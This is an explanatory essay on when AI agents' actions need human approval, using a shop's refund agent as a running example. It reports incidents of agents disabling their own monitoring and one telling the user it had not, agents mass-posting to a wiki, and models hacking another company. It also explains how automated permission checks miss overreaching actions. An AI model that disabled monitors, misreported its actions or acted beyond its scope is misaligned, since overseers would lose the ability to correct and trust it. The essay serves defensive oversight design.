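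Article 14 does not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to begin on 2 August. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics, employment and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

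A company must keep the two-person check however accurate its software becomes, but lawmakers could later have grounds to remove it. In the recital, they justified the check by the harm of a wrong match and did not mention a right to a human decision. If software came to make far fewer wrong matches than two trained people, a parliament could repeal the rule without contradicting its own reasons. The credit customer's claim to have someone answer for the decision would still hold even if software were more accurate than people.

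Making a person answerable for an automated decision is only useful if that person can really decide. An employee who signs 300 credit refusals a day, with no time to read them, mainly gives the employer someone to blame. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might test oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether it works. A checklist can confirm that a credit officer has an override button, but only an experiment could show whether the officer notices a wrongful refusal.

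### An agent that can change its own oversight

Monitoring depends on logs, alarms and limits. An agent that can edit the refund log, raise its own spending cap or mute the alarm can remove the protection that justified leaving it unattended. It may do so without intending to escape control, because it can treat an alarm that keeps interrupting its task like any other obstacle.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which AI agents it uses internally disabled their own monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while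 making a program match an existing example, then told the user that it had not.

OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour yet, but that it might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents tried too hard to finish the job. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI is working to make monitors harder to disable and developing tests for whether agents tend to evade them.

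The agent's reason for an action matters less to the shop than to OpenAI. If someone asks the agent to "cut down on unnecessary notifications" and it mutes the refund alarm, the alarm stays silent whether the agent was being helpful or evasive.

The second agent ran on GPT-6 Astra. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The October incident is consistent with that result, because Astra still received some flags, and a rate can't be calculated from one incident among an unknown number of tasks. But the incident shows that a model can improve on average and still remove a monitor.

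Ten years without a recorded mistake would not justify dropping this approval requirement, because the record comes from logs and alarms that the agent could have altered. A clean refund log is good evidence if the agent cannot write to it. If it can, the log might be clean because every refund was right or because the agent deleted the records of wrong ones. This is the strongest argument for requiring approval permanently, and it applies to minor changes too. Raising an alarm threshold from 10 refunds an hour to 12 does almost no harm in itself, but an agent that may do that without approval can raise it again the next day.

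These actions are hard to recognise, though. OpenAI's two agents each changed their own oversight without being asked to, as a small part of an ordinary coding job, so an approval gate that applies only to a tool named "edit permissions" would have missed both. The shop can protect itself better by running the monitor under a login that the agent doesn't have and raising an alarm when the monitor stops reporting.

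The rule can be looser for actions that increase control over the agent. The shop has little reason to make an agent wait before it lowers its own spending limit, pauses itself or reports its own error. A person should still review changes to alerts, because an agent that adds hundreds of new ones could bury the one that matters. At a software company whose agents write the monitoring code, prohibiting all such work would be impractical, so the agent can write the change and a person can decide whether it goes live.

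### One flaw in many copies

A hundred employees handling refunds will rarely all make the same mistake at the same time, but a hundred copies of one agent might, because they share the same model and often the same instructions. A message that tricks one copy will probably trick the others.

Suppose 100 shops each run a copy of the same system, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, one of the shops has a failure about every hundred days. If a single flaw causes all the failures and the same event triggers it everywhere, all 100 shops fail at once, about every 27 years on average. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. After five years, the shops with independent failures would have had about 18 in total. The shops with the shared flaw would have a five in six chance of having had none, so the more dangerous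 arrangement would probably look safer.

Agents can also repeat an unwanted action faster than people notice it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A person who made one inappropriate edit would be unlikely to make thousands more, though the number of posts doesn't measure harm or prove that a single flaw caused them all.

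Tests are limited because testers can recreate only the attacks and temptations they know about. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing them to. OpenAI later tested a model called Astra under similar conditions, and its rate of cheating was 0.0 per cent. The newsletter Transformer was sceptical of the implied reassurance that Astra would never cheat. The result is good evidence of how Astra responds to that kind of temptation, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to one that nobody has thought of.

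The danger of shared flaws is a reason to distrust an ordinary clean record, but it seldom justifies a permanent approval requirement by itself. The shop can also limit the damage with the $3,000 cap in its payment system, which limits the day's loss even if every copy of the agent has the same flaw. Approval may protect the shop less on such a day than the cap does. If the agent requested a wrong refund every minute, the reviewers would face 1,440 requests in a day and twelve hours of work, under pressure to clear the queue.

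The argument supports requiring human approval for refunds until the shop has tested the agent with deliberate attempts to trick it, and dropping that requirement only if refunds are capped. The agent should never be able to raise the cap without a person's approval, because the cap keeps losses affordable even on the worst day.

### If people stop being the better judges

It is doubtful that people will remain better judges than agents, though the argument so far may seem to assume they will. Agents keep improving, and a reviewer who has seen an agent be right a thousand times may check the next request less carefully.

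Human approval can be worth requiring even if the person is a worse judge than the agent. Suppose the agent rejects 98 per cent of bad deletion requests and an employee would reject only 60 per cent. Out of 1,000 bad requests, the agent lets 20 through. If the employee's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, the employee stops 12 of the 20. If the employee tends to be fooled by the same things, or trusts the agent's summary, the employee may stop almost none.

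The benefit therefore comes from having an independent check, which doesn't have to be done by a person. A model from another supplier that examines the database directly might stop 18 of the 20. If it did, the argument from irrecoverable loss would give the shop good reason to replace the employee with that model. So this argument supports a permanent second check, but whether a person should do it is an open question that depends on how well reviewers perform.

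The other arguments for always requiring human approval depend less on human skill. The credit customer wants someone to answer for the decision, and a model can't do that, however accurate it is. An agent that controls its own oversight has a conflict of interest. A company's bookkeeper may understand the accounts better than the auditor does, but that doesn't qualify the bookkeeper to audit them. Another AI model could watch the agent, but somebody has to decide who may change that model. Unless a person makes the final decision at some point, the system as a whole controls its own oversight.

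The objection is strongest where a refusal can also do harm. If an employee wrongly refuses a deletion, the shop keeps some old data for another day, but if a tired technician wrongly refuses to shut down an overheating machine, someone may get hurt. In the second case, giving a veto to a person who is less accurate than the system can make matters worse overall, even if that person stops some bad actions.

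### When waiting does harm

Some harm can happen before anyone has time to approve a response. A thief with a stolen card can empty an account while the bank's fraud team is asleep. Similarly, the shop's agent might detect at three in the morning that somebody is collecting refunds through newly added bank accounts. If every freeze needed approval, that person could keep collecting refunds until staff arrived.

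The shop can deal with this by giving a narrow authorisation in advance. A person approves a rule beforehand, and the agent may then act within it without asking again. For example:

> If more than ten refunds in one hour go to bank accounts that customers added the same day, the agent may freeze refunds to those accounts for two hours. It must alert the on-call supervisor immediately.

Each part of the rule limits what can go wrong. The payment system counts the refunds, so the agent can't declare an emergency by itself. The freeze only stops payments, and it ends after two hours if the supervisor never responds. A fraudster could trigger it to annoy honest customers, but those customers would only wait two hours for their money. In effect, the manager has moved one tightly defined action to monitoring, while permanently closing an account still needs approval.

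Advance permission to stop something is usually easier to justify than advance permission to start it, but stopping isn't always safe. Article 14 of the AI Act provides for a stop procedure that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state". A factory can stop a conveyor belt instantly, but stopping a cooling pump may cause the accident the operator wanted to prevent. Engineers have to work out what the safe state is before they authorise an agent to bring it about.

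The same reasoning about speed can be very dangerous when applied to nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists counts the erosion of "assured second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, among the hazards of AI. A government that fears losing this ability has a motive to let software launch nuclear weapons without waiting for a person. Advance authorisation of a launch has none of the features that make the refund freeze acceptable. Nobody can reverse a launch, it doesn't lapse after two hours, and the trigger would be a sensor reading that may be wrong. The time pressure is a stronger argument for weapons that can survive an attack than for automatic launch.

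### When no approval should count

Requiring human approval only makes sense if some of the requests should be approved. If none should, the requirement just adds the chance that someone will approve one by mistake or under pressure, or that an attacker will approve one using a stolen password.

The amended AI Act, for example, prohibits using AI to generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing identifiable people without their consent. These prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. They have no approval procedure because a reviewer's approval could not make these uses acceptable.

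The shop bans deleting the customer database for a more practical reason, which is that customer service never requires it. If the shop ever moves to a new system, an engineer can delete the old database.

Banning an agent from a dangerous task works less well when the task comes up regularly. Suppose the shop's backups fill the storage every week, and someone has to delete the oldest. If the manager bans the agent from touching them and assigns nobody else, an overworked employee may lend the agent a personal login, which has wider access and logs the agent's actions as the employee's. Always requiring human approval is safer than a ban that staff work around. The agent can list the backups it proposes to delete, the system can confirm that newer ones restore correctly, and a person can then approve the deletion.

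### "Never" and "not yet"

Two organisations can impose the same restriction today and still disagree about when it should end. For example, in a February 2026 statement about its dispute with the US defence department, Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Its main reason was that current models aren't reliable enough. It also wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and it had offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

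Anthropic prohibits this use on grounds that better evidence could remove. Some opponents of autonomous weapons hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes, because a person must be accountable. A test in which an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers would be relevant to Anthropic's position but not to theirs.

The US Defense Department's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where to deploy a system, against which kinds of target and for how long. Some missile defences need this flexibility because a person couldn't approve each interception in time. The directive relies mainly on testing and on review by senior officials before the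 military develops or fields certain autonomous weapons.

The directive also allows waivers of that review in cases of urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. A phrase like "human judgment" can cover anything from approving each shot to approving a deployment that lasts for weeks. Comparing such rules requires knowing what the person approves and who can waive the requirement.

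The shop's manager can avoid this vagueness by recording the reason for each approval gate next to the rule. If someone later proposes removing a gate because the agent has done well for a year, the manager can check the reason to see whether that year's record is relevant.

| Action | Main reason for approval | Could a good record remove the gate? | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | The shop may not recover the money | Yes, if the record includes attempts to trick the agent | A lower cap on the day's total |
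| Change the return period | Every customer gets the wrong terms, perhaps for weeks | Yes in principle, but one change a day provides little evidence | Trying the change on one customer in a hundred first |
| Delete old backups | The shop could lose its only good copy | Not in practice | A second copy that the agent can't reach |
| Refuse a customer credit | Someone has to answer for the decision | No | The customer's explicit consent, or a change in the law |
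| Raise the refund cap or mute its alarm | The agent would control its own oversight | No | Removing the agent's access altogether |

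## How often does human approval stop a dangerous action?

Always requiring human approval for an action prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses dangerous requests. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large study of how often people refuse such requests when a coding agent asks for permission. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

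A research vendor recruited the testers for what they understood to be a coding study. In a test environment, they used Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to permission prompts.

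Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The two sets of answers overlap like this:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or about 5 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16. Having a person review the commands that the check allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The earlier example, in which an employee stops 12 of the 20 bad deletions that an agent lets through, looks optimistic by comparison.

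People also did worse as the sessions went on, while the check's rate stayed the same. People refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, chance alone could shift the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. The set-up raises larger doubts. The project was artificial, so the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the study can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or a few careful people catch nearly all.

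Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It didn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

### What people approve in their own work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. They could still be reviewing carefully, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if only one request in a hundred were bad. However, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. They are willing to say no when they have something substantial to read, though many of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than any danger.

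Many actions never reach a person for approval. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to act without asking.

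Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. It was 70 per cent among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43 per cent among those who hadn't. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, so it can't establish why, but companies shouldn't assume that warning staff about agent failures will make them review requests more carefully.

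Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But these sessions aren't a random sample, because the company's safety software picked them when something in them looked wrong.

Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its software flagged, so we can't tell from the percentages which mode does less harm overall. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 3,000 auto sessions, perhaps because auto sessions run longer and contain more actions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto ones, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

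### Why reviewers miss what they are looking for

The simplest explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. A clerk who has clicked "approve" on fifty refunds may approve the fifty-first before reading the amount. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study fits this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

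Trust in a machine that is usually right has a similar effect, though that trust is partly reasonable. The shop's reviewer disagreed with 10 of the agent's 2,000 refunds, or one in 200. At thirty seconds per refund, that is an hour and forty minutes of reading for every disagreement. Spending that time on other work is tempting for a busy reviewer. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

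Psychologists have studied a third cause, rarity, in far more detail. People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss it more often when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists read the same breast scans in two settings. They missed 30 per cent of the cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening, but 12 per cent when cancers were common.

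The effect is stronger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The players saw plenty of other illegal items to keep them alert, so the difference came from how rare each kind was. A clerk who regularly catches duplicate refunds could still miss a rare request to raise the refund cap.

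People who miss rare targets can usually still recognise them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects, but its direction was very consistent. The analysis also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so teaching the shop's clerks to recognise fraud may not be enough.

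Lapses in attention may also be part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare and common targets. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

None of these experiments involved approving an agent's commands, and reading a line of text is different from searching an X-ray. But if the same effect applies, a more reliable agent makes its reviewer less effective. Suppose the shop's clerks catch bad requests at the same rates as the players found illegal items:

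| | Less reliable agent | More reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad requests | 200 (2%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Share the clerks catch | 92% | 27% |
| Bad requests that get through | 16 | About 7 |
| Cost of approval for each bad request stopped | About $14 | About $900 |

The second agent makes a twentieth as many mistakes, but the number that get through falls by only about half. The $2,500 the shop spends on approvals now stops very few mistakes, which is a good reason to move $40 refunds to monitoring. For an action that could cost $500,000, paying $900 to stop one bad request is worthwhile, but about seven in ten bad requests would still go through.

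### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, the date of Willison (2026), *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It handles each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores very broad allow rules.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions, such as protected files.
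3. It sends nearly everything else to a second AI model, which allows or blocks the action.

The second model works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If the action passes, it runs. If it fails, the model evaluates it again, reasoning step by step before allowing or blocking it.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it toward a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, because a web page or file could contain text meant to mislead it. As a result, the model sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if the agent proposes cancelling job 123, the model's input may not show whose job that is.

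By default, the model blocks more than twenty kinds of action, including releasing software to live systems, deleting cloud storage data in bulk and changing the agent's own permissions. A user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action, such as overwriting a project's shared history. A general request to "clean up" the project isn't enough. The user can approve the other blocked actions only by leaving auto mode. A company can also forbid an action in its central settings, and Claude Code will then block it before the model is involved.

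When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run.

### What automated checks miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the first version of auto mode's check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, for instance by deleting something the user hadn't meant it to delete. The check missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The test also left out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Among 10,000 ordinary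 actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent.

Those figures reflect a deliberate choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer needless blocks. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. A shop could use the first stage alone for its most serious actions. If it changed one live setting a day, this would cause a needless delay about once every twelve days.

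In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable check, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Two independent teams have tested harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits, such as a request to delete old files that didn't say whose. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests to test Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code.

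| Test | Actions the check should have blocked | Missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions beyond unclear limits | 81% | 32% of those the model judged |
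| Yang and colleagues | Actions beyond unclear limits | Claude Code 54%, Qwen Code 80%, Codex 93% | Claude Code 37%, Qwen Code 31%, Codex 10% |

The companies' tests and the independent ones produced such different results mainly because they used different test cases. A clearly dangerous command is easy to recognize, but deleting a colleague's old files looks just like deleting the user's own unless the model has information showing that the user meant only their own. In Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Ji and colleagues also found that more than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without having the model check them.

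Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch. On the 143 recorded actions, the miss rates of the products' checks fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and the checks also blocked fewer acceptable actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the check didn't reliably help. But the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so a busy manager's instructions would probably work less well.

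Yang and colleagues also found that giving a check the results from the agent's tools helped once the limits were clear, cutting misses from 9 to 2 per cent in a common test across several models. Anthropic withholds these results from its own check, which it found did worse when given both the tool results and the agent's messages. Its main reason for withholding them is to guard against text planted to mislead the check, which Yang and colleagues' test didn't include.

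Nobody has tested people on the same ambiguous cases, so it isn't known whether they would do better. Users do have the advantage of knowing whose files they meant, so approval may be more useful for clarifying what the user wants than for spotting dangerous commands.

### What follows for permanent gates

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, although it found that people miss 86 per cent of dangerous commands. The testers saw the dangerous command among routine prompts, and an engineer who reviews only one live change a week may read it properly. No study here measured how well people do in that situation. The closest figure is from early in a session, when testers refused 17 per cent of dangerous commands.

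Some experienced users follow similar advice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session but doesn't let it approve messages to other people.

Even a poor reviewer can be worth paying for. Suppose an approval costs 25 cents, a bad deletion costs $500,000, and the reviewer stops 13.6 per cent of bad requests. Review then pays for itself as long as at least one request in about 270,000 is bad. But a reviewer who lets six in seven bad deletions through shouldn't be the main protection against losing the database. A 30-day delay before erasure, or a backup that the agent can't reach, allows recovery even when a tired reviewer approves a bad deletion.

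Human approval should also follow an automated check, not replace it. Claude Code lets users require approval for certain commands, but it applies that rule before the action reaches the model that checks actions. The person then decides without that model's help, even though it did far better than people in Anthropic's own study. A company that builds its own approval step can run the check first and show the person only the actions it hasn't blocked. Anthropic also warns that whether the rule applies depends on how the agent writes the command, so the payment system or database should enforce the most important approval requirements.

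In Yang and colleagues' test, the Codex check approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always for reasons such as that the effect was small or reversible. A check like this could also let an agent weaken its own oversight through small, reversible changes, such as raising an alarm threshold from 10 refunds an hour to 12. A fixed rule should therefore stop the agent from changing its own oversight, however harmless each change looks.

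If a shop requires human approval so that someone is accountable for a decision, such as refusing credit, a clerk who approves out of habit defeats the purpose. The shop therefore has to give the clerk enough time and information to reach a different conclusion.

### Ways to make approval work better

The most obvious improvement is to ask less often. Trębacz and colleagues describe what typically happens to 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated check denied 7 of them, the agent found a safer way in 4 of those cases, and only 3 reached a person. Someone who sees those 3 requests knows that the check has already denied them, so bad requests are no longer rare among the ones they review. The search experiments suggest that this person would be more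 alert, but OpenAI didn't measure this. The arrangement also doesn't stop a bad action that the check approves.

Another method, which *Aegis OS* (2026) proposes, is to let an agent work on a private copy of the files and ask for approval once, when the task is finished. In a simulation, this cut the number of prompts by 94 per cent, to 50 for 1,500 actions. The simulation assumed that people take five seconds to answer a prompt and didn't test whether they would notice a bad change. Since each prompt covers about thirty actions, five seconds may not be long enough to review them. Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent for the start of a session also suggests that fewer prompts alone won't make people good reviewers.

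People seem more willing to disagree when they are asked to approve a plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. A plan shows the first kind of problem before the agent acts. If a batch of forty kettles were faulty, for example, a manager could approve one plan to refund the forty customers $40 each, to the cards they paid with, instead of answering forty prompts. The 39 per cent rejection rate makes this promising, but it doesn't show how often people reject dangerous plans. The payment system must also enforce the plan, or the agent could add a forty-first refund.

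The information in the prompt probably matters as well. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Such a command may start a program without revealing what the program will do. In 31 of the 290 reports of mishandled files, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed choice. A preview would list the files to be deleted, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could recover them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. But careful people may do both, and no experiment here tested whether previews help reviewers catch more dangerous actions.

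Tying an approval to the exact action stops the agent from treating approval of one refund as permission for another. Anthropic's check repeatedly made this kind of mistake with users' consent. Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that precise permissions help automated checks, but they don't show that precision makes a person more attentive, so a clerk may still approve a refund to a thief even when the request describes it exactly.

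A second reviewer helps less than you might expect. If two people each caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25 per cent. But their mistakes often coincide. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work showing that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes later evidence as mixed. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches still makes two people responsible, but the shop shouldn't count on a second clerk to double its protection.

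Planted tests have the best experimental support of these methods, though only from visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked, and they also caused more false alarms. Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with extra targets spread through the task, asking 102 students to find a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of 250 displays. For 50 of the students, they scattered 50 more displays among these, each with a known T, and showed the students afterwards where it was. The other 52 saw their 50 extra displays in a single burst, with a T in half of them and feedback after each. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms.

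The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often researchers had planted it. If the shop plants only duplicate refunds, its clerks may get better at spotting duplicates without getting better at noticing a request to raise the refund cap.

Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared planted tests with a second reader on imitation breast scans, keeping the workload the same. With planted tests, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not convincingly improve. That may be acceptable for the shop, because a wrongly refused refund can be paid an hour later, but it would be less acceptable for an emergency shutdown.

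Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every decision whether they were right makes them even more likely to assume that nothing is wrong, probably because nearly every message confirms that assumption. The shop should therefore give clerks feedback on the planted requests, rather than telling them they were right after each ordinary refund.

Planted tests also measure how often reviewers catch problems. Many countries require airports to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and screeners who fall below a set standard have to retrain. The shop could mix ten fake bad requests into its 211 real ones each day and set the payment system to ignore any fakes that a clerk approves. After twenty working days, the manager would know the clerks' overall catch rate to within about seven percentage points. If they caught only 30 of the 200 fakes, the manager would know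 not to rely on their approval to prevent a serious loss.

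## How long a record of reliable operation is enough?

The shop's manager can use planted tests to measure what share of bad requests the clerks catch. The manager can then compare what approval saves with what it costs, and calculate how low the agent's failure rate must be for monitoring to be cheaper. The agent's record has to be long enough to show a rate that low. About 48 clean cases are enough for a $40 refund, but deleting a large company's database would require a record of about 5,000 years of weekly deletions.

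### When monitoring costs less than approval

The comparison uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes through and nobody does anything about it.
- r is the share of that loss that approval avoids.
- m is the share that monitoring avoids, for instance by getting money back.
- c is the extra cost of approval, including staff time and the customer's wait.

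Under monitoring, the average loss per action is p × L × (1 − m). Under approval it is p × L × (1 − r), plus the cost c. Monitoring is therefore cheaper when:

> p × L × (r − m) < c

The left side is what approval saves on an average action, and the right side is what approval costs. The two are equal at the break-even failure rate, p = c ÷ (L × (r − m)).

Suppose the clerks stop 80 per cent of bad refunds and the shop recovers half of the money lost on the rest. Approval then avoids 90 per cent of the loss, so r is 0.9. Monitoring alone recovers half, so m is 0.5. A clerk's thirty seconds cost 25 cents, and the manager might value the customer's wait at another 75 cents, which makes c $1. Compared with monitoring alone, approval saves $40 × (0.9 − 0.5), or $16, on each bad refund. Approval is worth its $1 cost only if at least one refund in 16 is bad, a break-even rate of 6.25 per cent.

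### What a clean record can show

An agent that has never failed may still have a failure rate above zero, because it may have been lucky. The manager needs to know how high that rate could be before a clean record would be very unlikely.

If the failure rate is p, the chance that one case is clean is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning one failure doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't reject therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the highest rate they can't reject is about 3/n.

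Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been seen. After 100 refunds without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 refunds are too few to establish that.

The bound reaches the break-even rate when n = 3 × L × (r − m) ÷ c. For the refund, that is 3 × 16, or 48 clean cases.

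The shop could choose a lower standard than 95 per cent confidence. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are safe, notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 11 clean refunds would be enough. But the shop makes 60 refunds a day, so the lower standard would save less than a day, and the shop might as well use the stricter one.

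### The same calculation for a deletion

Suppose a wrong deletion would cost a larger company $5 million. An engineer spends half an hour reviewing each request, at a cost of $50, and catches 90 per cent of the bad ones. Nobody can recover the deleted data, so monitoring avoids none of the loss.

| | Refund | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (L) | $40 | $5 million |
| Share approval avoids (r) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
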